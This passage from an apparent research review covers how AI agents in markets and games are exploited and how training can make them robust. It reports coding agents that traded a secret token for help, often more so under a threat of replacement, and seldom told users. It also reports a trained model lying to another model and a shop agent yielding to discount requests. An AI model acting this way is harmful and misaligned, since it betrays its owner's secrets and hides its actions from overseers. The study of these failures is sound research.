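Sellers could also gain an advantage without lying, by replying first. Even Claude Sonnet, which resisted false claims, accepted the first of three proposals 93 per cent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 87 per cent of the time and GPT-4o every time. Random choice would give 33 per cent. The percentages are multiples of about 6.7, which suggests that each model made only around 15 choices, but the preference is too strong to be chance. A seller who learns to answer quickly with a poor offer is using an adversarial policy.

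When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44 per cent with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning), but by only 4 per cent with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer shopping agents may do better.

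### A shopkeeper who can't say no

Customers may be able to exploit a selling agent just by asking. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, describes how staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes. The agent also lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away.

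One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the discounts came mainly from the model's disposition, although failing to stick to its own decision was also a failure of reasoning.

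In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, and the shop largely stopped losing money. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and customers received more refunds and store credit instead. Anthropic attributed the improvement more to the checking procedures than to the manager, which probably shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please.

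### Trading a secret for help

In November 2026, the software company AE Studio tested whether coding agents would give up a secret in return for help. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes how nine agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding an access token that their instructions explicitly identified as secret. They could enter a forum of 24 other agents that had the solution, but only by handing over the token and running an unfamiliar setup script.

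Agents gave away the token in 15 per cent of 181 trials and ran the script in 24 per cent. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2 per cent and zero. This suggests that agents rarely volunteer a secret to strangers but will sometimes trade it for something they need.

Pressure to finish the task made agents less careful. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent without the threat.

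The agents seldom told their users what they had done. Of 43 that handed over the token, only 8 mentioned it without prompting, but all 43 acknowledged it when asked. For the script, 15 of 117 cases came to light without prompting and 109 after a direct question. (These counts are higher than the rates for the 181 trials imply, so they presumably include other runs.)

The agents seem to have leaked the secret because of a disposition to put finishing the task ahead of protecting it, and the effect of pressure supports this. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since the instructions were clear and the agents could later report what they had done. Running an unknown script may also reflect poor judgement about the danger.

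GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. TechRadar emphasises that the models that leaked were cheaper, but they also came from different developers, so price may not be the cause. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, advises people to assume that outsiders can access anything the model can. Not giving an agent access to secrets would prevent this kind of leak without making the agent refuse ordinary requests for help.

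### How well matrix games predict conduct in markets

A matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is one that a table of payoffs can describe completely. How often a model cooperates in these games is a poor guide to how it bargains, even in other simple games. When Affonso had models divide a sum of money, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of it, regardless of how often they cooperated elsewhere.

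Claude Opus 4.6 was the model most likely to cooperate overall in Affonso's tests, and it often cooperated in the last round. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, fit this pattern only partly in ContractSim, where it broke the fewest contracts as a customer but the most as a supplier. The comparison is loose because the model versions and prompts differ. Affonso gave models the rules and asked for a move, while ContractSim instructed agents to maximise their own gain.

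Changing only the story can also alter a model's behaviour. Sajja and Zimmermann rewrote one of their catering environments as a contract for AI computing services, keeping the rules the same but multiplying every sum of money by 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all counterparts, Claude Opus 5's rate of breaking the contract first rose from 32 to 57 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 58 to 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate barely changed, from 24 to 27. If a new story can change behaviour this much in the same game, a cooperation rate from a game with lettered moves is weak evidence of how an agent will treat a real supplier.

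Matrix games show whether a model retaliates, forgives or defects when retaliation is impossible. They don't test the weaknesses that mattered most in the simulated market, because the payoffs are stated, the history is accurate and there are no rival offers to compare. The player also bears its own losses, whereas in the AE Studio test the agent got help with its task while its owner lost the secret. An agent that is good at protecting its own score could therefore still endanger the person it works for.

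## Can a language model be trained to resist an opponent trained to exploit it?

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that developers train language models mostly as single agents, treating everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Models can instead be trained by playing against each other, with each rewarded for its own score, much as KataGo learned Go. In social dilemmas, models trained this way stop losing to cheats, but they also become greedy and stop cooperating.

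Piche and colleagues therefore tried a training method meant to produce conditional cooperation. They then trained new opponents against the resulting agents, which few studies of language models do.

### Three games with the same temptation

All three of their games last ten rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and never named the game, so that a model could not reproduce advice about the game from its training data.

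In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. They claim quantities at the same time. If the claims for an item exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to what they claimed. Over many rounds, both do best by leaving each item to whoever values it more.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other at 1. Each player sends one message before they make their claims, to find out who has the winning hand. Both hands and both claims become public at the end of the round, so a player can punish a lie in the next round.

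If the players are honest and leave all the coins to the winning hand, the player holding it gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so both average 50 when each wins half the hands. The player with the losing hand can instead claim all ten coins and get five, which earns it 5 points and reduces the other player's score by 50. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5 points. That is also each player's security value, because a player who claims all ten coins gets at least five whatever the other does.

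### Ordinary training produces greed

Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters through ordinary self-play, rewarding each model only for its own score. In all three games, every model ended up earning what greedy players earn.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than that and drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models improved briefly before their play collapsed into greed, while Llama and Gemma became greedy without improving first. The trained models claimed as much as possible of every item, even those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

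A partner that hasn't learned to retaliate gives the model no reason to hold back.

Models rewarded for the two players' combined score cooperate well with each other but can be exploited by greedy models. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy models, they averaged 17.5 points, while the greedy models averaged 50.6.

Generosity accounts for at most 2.5 of the 10 points these cooperators lost relative to the security value, and blunders account for the rest. A cooperator that gave up every coin when it had the losing hand and claimed every coin when it had the winning one would still average 25 against a greedy player. These cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they must sometimes have claimed too little while holding the winning hand, which helps nobody.

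### A small model that learned to lie to a large one

Ordinary training also works as a method of attack. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. The attacker did badly at first but began to win after about 50 training steps, and its lead kept growing. The researchers repeated the experiment three times and report the average.

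Some of the attacker's gains came from lying about whose hand was stronger. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would assert that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the game that the researchers examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and not with the possibility that the other player was lying. If such a lie persuades the player with the winning hand to give up all ten coins, that player loses 50 points compared with claiming everything, and the liar gains only 5.

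This is a blunder, since the model could check that rock beats scissors without doing any worse with an honest partner. It may also be easy to avoid, because GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it thinks before answering. The researchers did not repeat the attack at a higher setting.

GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, began to lose in the same way after about 150 steps. That result comes from one training run, which cost about $300 in fees and took 56 hours on one graphics processor. Both victims date from 2025. The experiments are good evidence that a much smaller model can find a weakness like this cheaply, but weak evidence about models that reason at length.

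### Opponent shaping, from LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping, unlike ordinary training, takes the other player's learning into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two players' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first player's expected reward. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step it expects its opponent to learn next. What the opponent learns depends on how the agent treats it, so this adds a term to the agent's update:

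η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first bracket is how much the agent would gain from a change in its opponent's policy. The second is how much the agent's own policy affects the opponent's incentive to make that change. η is the size of the opponent's learning steps. For example, retaliation gives the opponent more reason to cooperate, so the extra term pushes the agent toward learning to retaliate.

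Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on small policies in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06, compared with 20.8 per cent and −1.98 for pairs of ordinary learners.

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated learner could exploit LOLA, using an opponent that modeled its opponent as a LOLA agent and tried to shape that agent's learning. It averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 a second LOLA agent would have averaged in its place. But both kinds of opponent improve by making small changes to their current strategy. The researchers left attackers that search more widely for later work. Wider search is how attackers found the weaknesses in Go programs.

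LOLA also assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour. The computation needed for LOLA's extra term also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is too much for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, achieved a similar effect with less computation. They assume only that the opponent wants reward and tends to choose the actions it expects to bring the most. They prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term has the same basic form as theirs.

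The method relies on an action's advantage, which is how much more reward it brings than the player would expect on average from that position. Ordinary training makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the player's own advantage, A₁(t) in round t. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

A₂(t) is the other player's advantage in the current round. The sum measures how well the agent itself has done so far. Because γ is slightly less than 1, recent rounds count for more. The constant β sets the strength of the whole extra term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. The sign of the extra term depends on two things:

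| | Action helps the other player | Action hurts the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has done well lately** | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
| **Agent has done badly lately** | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, the settings for Split No-Comm, and the agent is considering a concession that loses it 1 point and gives the other player 3. If its only earlier round had an advantage of +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The total is then −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 3.86, so training encourages the concession despite the immediate loss. If the earlier round had an advantage of −2, the total is −5.86, and training discourages the concession much more strongly than the 1-point loss alone would.

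The agent therefore learns to return favours and punish greed without being programmed to. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' small networks learned a strategy that, averaged over ten runs, was close to tit-for-tat.

They also tested a game in which seven players harvest apples that stop growing back if the players pick too many. Five copies of their agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. Their agents scored 1.63 on a scale where 1 is the score of a baseline exploiter, and the best competing method scored 0.94. The 1.63 is from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, with one extra term for each of the other players.

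Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a sign of stability, but mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so if training reaches it, the formula gives the agents no push to leave.

### Making the method work for language models

To calculate an advantage, the training algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward. Smaller systems use a second network to predict it, but this often makes language-model training unstable. Piche and colleagues instead run several games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands. They take the reward a player earns from a given round onwards and subtract the average reward from the same round onwards in the other games. Since the hands are the same, any difference comes from what the players did.

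They also keep a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In half the training games the opponent comes from this buffer, and in the rest it is the current version. Each saved version is a small set of extra weights for a shared base model, so many of them can be stored in little space.

The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table gives the average reward per round over three training runs when an agent plays itself. For comparison, mutual greed earns 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split.

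| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without the buffer** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without the group average** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the extra term** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The extra term is essential in every game. The buffer matters most in Split No-Comm. The group average matters most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make rewards vary widely.

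Without the extra term, the model did not learn to cooperate by training against old versions of itself, but it might have learned with more varied opponents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when their opponents included many random fixed strategies as well as other learners, but ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner. Earlier versions of one agent are probably too similar to each other to have the same effect as the varied opponents.

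The strength of the extra term, β, also needs tuning. Agents become greedy if β is too low, and if it is too high they can increase the extra term by making choices that are bad for themselves. Piche and colleagues tried three values and chose a different one for each game. An agent that faces many kinds of situation would need one value that works in all of them, or some way to adjust it.

### How the aligned agents fared

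Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment eight times from different random starts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to constant defectors. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, where "aligned" agents were trained with Advantage Alignment, cooperators were trained to maximize the combined score, and defectors were trained to maximize their own score.

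| Pairing | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator and cooperator** | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Cooperator and defector** | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Defector and defector** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Aligned and aligned** | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Aligned and defector** | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Aligned and cooperator** | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a defector, the aligned agent falls 1.3 points a round below its security value, compared with 10 for the cooperator. This is a large improvement, but the agent is still more forgiving or more error-prone than tit-for-tat. An agent that gives way to a defector once with a losing hand loses 5 points, while the aligned agent loses about 13 over ten rounds. In Split No-Comm, the aligned agent earned 82.0, just below its security value of 82.5, while the defector earned 86.5.

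The aligned agents cooperate less well with each other than the cooperators do, largely because two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when it generated text and those the training software calculated for the same text, which corrupted the updates. The models then began to ignore the required format. A developer could test for greed and discard such runs, but only after paying for the training.

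The aligned agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the two greedy runs might fully explain this. If those runs treated cooperators as the defectors did, the other six averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44. In Split No-Comm, the aligned agents averaged 134 points and the cooperators 102.7, and removing two greedy runs in the same way would still leave a gap of about 131 to 114. So even the runs that learned to cooperate seem to have learned to take more from a partner that never retaliates.

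An agent trained to maximize reward has no incentive to avoid exploiting an opponent that can't retaliate, because its training objective doesn't reward restraint. The LAFF algorithm likewise exploits learners that accept any terms.

Prompting a model to cooperate conditionally takes far fewer resources than training it to. When Piche and colleagues instructed the untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma. In the two splitting games it failed to cooperate reliably, even though the prompt defined cooperation and defection. The model presumably had trouble applying the rule when each move required it to compare values or interpret a message.

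The method may not transfer easily to other models. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs failed after about 400 steps, when the model's output became increasingly random and malformed. Different settings might have worked, but so far the method has succeeded with only one family of models.

### Training a new attacker against the aligned agent

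An agent that does well against familiar defectors may still be exploitable by a new opponent, as the attacks on hardened Go programs showed. Piche and colleagues therefore froze their aligned agents and trained a new model against them, using the same kind of training that had taught a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the new model learned to cooperate.

Ordinary training led the other player to cooperate with the aligned agent because the aligned agent already punished greed. A defector earns 30 points a round from an aligned agent, while agents that cooperate with it earn around 40. The same training made pairs of models greedy when neither punished greed.

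This is the best evidence so far that a language model can resist an opponent trained against it without giving up cooperation, but it comes from only one round of attack by one method. Each attack took about 12 hours on one processor, a quarter of the time needed to train an aligned agent for this game, and, like some attacks in Go, may have stopped too early. A larger model might also invent more persuasive lies than a 7-billion-parameter one.

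The attacker was also self-interested. An opponent whose only objective was to lower the victim's score could hold the aligned agent to 26.2 points just by defecting, and nobody has trained one to see whether it could lower the score further.

A more demanding approach would be to train against such attackers. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for small networks in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their system learns a rule for updating an agent's policy after each match. In each of six rounds, they freeze the rule, train an exploiter against it, add the exploiter to the pool of opponents and resume training. The exploiter can see the agent's current policy before choosing its own, so it has more information than most real attackers would.

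The resulting agents ranked first on average in a tournament against established opponent-shaping methods, but this is weaker evidence of resistance than if a new opponent had been trained to exploit them and failed.

### Exploiting a model that keeps learning

Piche and colleagues froze the victim in each attack. When the victim keeps learning, an attacker can use that learning against it.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can exploit the way its victim learns, using a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They played in sets of 20 rounds, and the victim updated its weights after each set. The attacker kept a running count of outcomes over five sets and updated its weights only after the fifth. Its reward covered all five sets, so it could gain from moves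 that changed the victim's later behavior in its favor.

When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round. With an attacker present, the victim earned 0.10 and the attacker 3.96, close to the most it could get. The attacker first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it again until it defected almost all the time.

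The victim ended up earning far less than its security value of 1, unlike the victims of Press and Dyson's extortioners. The researchers trained the victim only to increase its own reward, so generosity can't explain the loss.

The attack worked in matching pennies too, a zero-sum game where two equal players average zero. The attacker won 0.99 points a round out of a possible 1. The attack also worked in the prisoner's dilemma against victims that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, although the less cooperative ones needed more encouragement first. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each victim, so these were adaptive attacks.

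The victims, however, had no defence, because they remembered only the previous round and treated their opponent as part of the environment. Nobody has yet tried ShapeLLM on an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and allowed to keep learning, which would be a harder test for both methods.

Shaping can also help the other player, depending on what the shaper's owner rewards. In a stag hunt, two ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points, while a shaper led its partner to hunt the stag and both averaged 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation, its partner earned 2.86 points instead of 1.

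### A buyer trained to bargain

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to resist a different kind of pressure, from a seller who wants a high price. The buyer was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was another copy. They haggled over real products from Amazon listings. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost.

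After a sale, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

If the budget is $50, the cost is $30 and the price is $35, the buyer earns a reward of 15/20 = 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. When the cost is higher than the budget, any sale gives a negative reward, so the buyer should leave. The software computes the reward from the final numbers, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

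Over the first 12 training steps, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then began to walk away, and the buyer's reward stopped rising for several steps. It made more moderate offers until about step 30, then lowered them again, but now argued persuasively enough to keep about 90 per cent of possible deals.

With a $56 budget for one product, the untrained model opened at $50 and offered the full $56 in its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30, insisting it could go no higher.

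The table shows average rewards against different sellers. Liu and colleagues produced the last three by instructing the seller to be hostile or manipulative.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral Qwen model** | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.408 | 0.182 | −0.274 |
| **Begging** | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| **Insulting** | 0.499 | 0.126 | −0.158 |
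| **Unyielding** | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.369 |

The trained buyer did better than much larger models, including one with a trillion parameters, and its skill carried over to a stronger seller that it had not trained against. The untrained model had negative scores even though it could have scored 0 by leaving, so much of its weakness was plain error.

The hostile sellers in these tests followed a script and could not learn what worked on this particular buyer, so none of the tests was an adaptive attack. A seller trained against a frozen copy of the buyer might learn that the buyer's "final" offers are bluffs and wait for a better one.

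The experiment does include an adaptive attack, but the seller is the victim, because Liu and colleagues trained the buyer against a frozen seller. In completed deals, the buyer took 84 per cent of the difference between its budget and the seller's cost. The software prevented the seller from selling below cost, so it never lost money.

Hard bargaining can also make the buyer lose deals that would have benefited both sides. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

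### Penalising exploitation directly

Arumugam and colleagues tried to make resistance part of the training goal itself. Their Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization gives a model the score

payoff − λₑ · exploitation − λ꜀ · collusion − λₓ · harm to others.

The exploitation term is the advantage that a fixed pool of hostile strategies gains over the model. The collusion term measures how readily the model joins a partner in harmful coordination, such as keeping bids low in an auction. The last term covers wider losses, such as those from failed negotiations. The weights λ vary by game.

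Arumugam and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 with about 4 billion parameters, first to imitate rule-based strategies and then on the new score. The table gives the hostile pool's average advantage in several of the games. Lower is better, and the units differ between games.

| Game and model | Original model | After imitation | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen** | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
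| **One-item negotiation, Qwen** | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| **Three-item negotiation, Gemma** | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| **Auction, Qwen** | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Imitation often made the models easier to exploit, apparently because many of the examples taught them to concede. In the last two rows, the new training reversed most of that increase, leaving the model slightly more exploitable than at the start. But Gemma's payoff in the three-item negotiation rose by 81 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new training left Gemma no less exploitable than the original model.

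It is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training algorithm compares games within a group by subtracting the group's average score from each game's score. Suppose two games in a group score 3 and 1, which is 1 above and 1 below their average. If both receive a penalty of 5, the scores become −2 and −4, which are still 1 above and 1 below the average, so the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns.

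Arumugam and colleagues say they avoid this problem by measuring exploitation separately for each game. But their published algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every game in a group, so the penalty would cancel there too. If their code follows the published algorithm, the improvements came from training on payoffs alone.

The tests also used no newly trained attacker. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, the hostile pool eventually had no advantage over either model, which Arumugam and colleagues interpret as convergence to equilibrium play. But the pool contained only two strategies, an approximation of equilibrium play and a player that always bets. A model that loses to neither can still lose to a third. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate an exact best response to each model, which would have shown whether it had reached equilibrium play.

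Even against this pool, the result depended on when training stopped. The pool's advantage over the original Qwen model was 0.705. It fell to zero after 75 steps of the new training, then rose to 0.847 by the end, leaving the final model easier to exploit than the original. Arumugam and colleagues advise developers to monitor exploitability throughout training and choose the best version, but how reliable that choice is depends on the attackers used to test each version.

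## When does guarding against exploitation make an agent defect?

An agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gets at least its security value, whatever its opponent does. But it also defects on every partner who would have cooperated. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make language models greedy in this way, and a developer who tested them only against attackers would consider this a success.

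### Two ways to misjudge a partner

An agent that has to decide whether a partner is hostile can mistakenly trust a defector or punish a cooperator. Under the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it loses 1 point a round by trusting a constant defector, and 2 points a round once a cooperator it has punished retaliates.

Suppose the agent cooperates for five trial rounds, then chooses whether to cooperate or defect for the rest of the game. Honest partners are still learning during the trial and defect by mistake in one round in ten. Defectors try to hide, so they defect in only half the trial rounds. After the trial, honest partners stop making mistakes and cooperate for as long as the agent does, while defectors always defect.

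The agent needs a threshold, which is the number of trial defections that will make it retaliate. If q is the share of defectors among its partners, it should retaliate after seeing k defections when

q · P(k | defector) · 1 > (1 − q) · P(k | honest) · 2.

The left side is the expected loss from trusting this partner, and the right side is the expected loss from punishing it. The table shows how often each threshold leads to each mistake. The last three columns give the average points lost per round after the trial, compared with an agent that knows what kind of partner it has.

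| Retaliates after | Honest partners punished | Defectors trusted | Loss if 10% are defectors | Loss if 50% are defectors | Loss if 90% are defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 defection** | 41% | 3% | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| **2 defections** | 8% | 19% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| **3 defections** | 0.9% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| **4 defections** | 0.05% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The best threshold is three defections when 10 per cent of partners are defectors, two when half are, and one when 90 per cent are. If an agent used a threshold of one when only 10 per cent of partners were defectors, it would lose 0.74 points a round, far more than the 0.10 it would lose by never retaliating.

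The threshold also depends on how much the agent loses by trusting a defector. If it loses 20 points a round instead of 1, it should retaliate after two defections even when only 10 per cent of partners are defectors.

Changing the threshold makes one mistake less common and the other more common, but better evidence can reduce both. With ten trial rounds and a threshold of three defections, the agent would punish 7 per cent of honest partners and trust 5 per cent of defectors. However, the longer trial also gives a defector five more rounds in which to take advantage of the agent.

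The agent is also more likely to discover that it has wrongly trusted a defector than that it has wrongly punished a conditional cooperator. If it trusts a defector, it sees new defections every round and can change its mind. But when it punishes a conditional cooperator, the partner starts defecting too, which seems to confirm that the agent was right to punish it.

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) test something similar with information instead of moves. In one, a Claude model chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The model had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent as the lying rate rose, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

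In the other experiment, agents did worse if they put too little trust in what a single member said. Groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only individual members had favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

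### Longer memories and less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer record of past interactions often makes language models stop cooperating, even though it should help an agent distinguish an honest mistake from hostility.

Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with the number of past rounds they could see set between 0 and 80. The players were told to maximise their long-term reward and knew that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round. They played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game of paying into a shared pot, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player claims a sum of money and gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The table shows how the percentage of cooperative moves changed when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80.

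| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared pot | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
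| **Mistral 7B** | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder 32B** | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues found a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some declines are small, such as Mistral's in the trust game, and each figure averages only three runs, which sometimes differed greatly. But several are too large to dismiss. A developer who tested only the prisoner's dilemma would have missed most of them, since five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game.

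The proposed cause is that models with a long history stop reasoning about the future. Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that words about trust and sustained cooperation were rarer with long histories than with short ones, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. In the combinations where cooperation survived, the reasoning contained more language about long-term consequences.

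The content of the history matters more than its length. Replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation substantially restored cooperation in all five models tested. This is consistent with punishment of a cooperator producing evidence that seems to justify more punishment. One stray defection provokes retaliation, and both defections stay in view for 80 rounds. With a two-round memory, they soon drop out of view.

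However, shortening an agent's memory isn't a safe way to prevent defection. In a three-player game, Liu and colleagues placed one GPT-OSS-20B agent that remembered two rounds with two that remembered 80. The agent with the shorter memory cooperated 33 percentage points more often than the others. They describe this as resilience, but an agent that keeps contributing while its partners hold back is also easy to exploit.

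Removing the written reasoning has mixed effects too. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered without reasoning first, even with an 80-round history. When it reasoned first, it cooperated 7 per cent of the time. But Gemma, with the same history, earned more from the shared pot when it reasoned (about 1.3 points a round) than when it didn't (1.0, the payoff when nobody contributes).

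To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the shared-pot game. With an 80-round history, the trained model cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time in all four games. They chose the examples by their style of reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. The results also come from play among cooperative copies, where a model that cooperates with anyone would score just as well, even though a defector could exploit it.

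### Withholding help that costs nothing

If an agent loses nothing by trusting a defector, it has no reason to retaliate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut built such a game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. An agent could ask others for the pieces it lacked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept the piece too. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

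A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that figure, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Capability did not predict performance across the eight models, despite the paper's title.

Models could score low because they were unwilling to help or because they played poorly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the score depended mainly on whether the models answered. When software answered every request, the score depended on whether the models asked for the right pieces and submitted finished tasks. The table gives scores as a percentage of the simple program's score.

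| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
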